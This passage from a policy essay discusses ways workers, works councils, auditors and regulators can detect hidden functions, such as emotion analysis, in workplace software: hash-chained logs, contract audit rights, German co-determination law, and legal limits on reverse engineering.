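where eₙ is the newest entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the procedure that computes hashes. If somebody alters an old entry, every later hash changes. Workers' representatives who receive the latest hash each week could compare it with the log and detect the change, even if they could not read the entries.

This protects entries only after the software has written them. If the log records only the use of a switch, it will miss a function that starts another way, as Power Peg did when Knight Capital reused its flag, so the function itself should write an entry each time it runs. A supplier could still build a version that writes nothing, so relying on the log means trusting the software. Somebody also has to read the log, since warning emails at Knight went unread.

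### Audit rights in purchasing contracts

An employer has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. It can ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM) with each release, a declaration of inactive functions, notice before any of them changes, and a log that includes the supplier's own actions. It can also ask for the right to have an independent auditor inspect the supplier's servers. An audit is especially useful for hosted products, because customers can't find out what happens on those servers by inspecting code or monitoring traffic.

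Small customers will struggle to get such terms. Large cloud companies usually offer a report from an auditor they hired, and those reports tend to cover general security. An auditor could examine the servers carefully without checking whether a voice model runs on both sides of a call. Even an audit that checks the right things describes the system only during the period it covers.

Audit rights in a purchase contract belong to the employer, who may be misusing the function. Workers benefit only if their representatives receive the results, either under the contract or from the employer. Under the AI Act, regulators can demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

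### Works councils

In many European countries, employees elect a works council to represent them. German employers need the council's agreement before they introduce technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this rule to cover any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A finished staff-analysis function could therefore require the council's agreement even if the employer promised never to use it. German law also entitles a council to an outside expert when it has to assess AI.

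A council can negotiate conditions before the product arrives. For example, it could require the supplier to split the activation key, so that the employer holds one half and the council the other. A manager would then need the council's help to use the function, and the council would know about every activation that used the key.

Consultation cannot reveal functions the employer does not know about. If the supplier never mentioned an emotion function, the employer may honestly tell the works council there is none. The council also cannot see what runs on the supplier's servers unless it has negotiated access to logs or audits. Many workplaces have no council, and their workers may depend on regulators or outside researchers.

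### Legal risks for researchers and trade secrets

Independent researchers can get into legal trouble for taking products apart. American copyright law prohibits breaking the technical locks that protect software. An exemption covers good-faith research into security flaws, but an emotion function that works as designed is not obviously a security flaw. Licence terms also often forbid reverse engineering. EU law lets lawful users observe and test a program, but their right to convert it back into readable code is much narrower and mainly covers making other software work with it.

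Regulators have sometimes supported such restrictions. In July 2015, the EPA objected to proposed copyright exemptions for work on car software because it feared owners would tamper with emission controls. Two months later, it accused Volkswagen of hiding a defeat device in its cars' software. The EPA's concern was reasonable, but an exemption limited to inspection would let researchers look for hidden functions without permitting anyone to sell modified software.

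Suppliers can declare that a product has an emotion function without explaining how the function works or disclosing its weights, so they would have a weak case for objecting that the declaration reveals trade secrets. They would have a stronger case if they had not yet announced the product. A requirement to declare NameTag in January 2026, for example, would have revealed Meta's plans to its competitors.

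A regulator could receive such declarations in confidence. The American emission rules already allow for secrecy in one case. They instruct makers of certain heavy vehicles to mark confidential business information when giving the EPA access to data from the vehicles' computers. Confidential filing would leave buyers and workers uninformed, but the regulator could compare the declarations with what researchers later found. A company that wanted to keep an unreleased function secret even from the regulator could leave it out of the product until launch.
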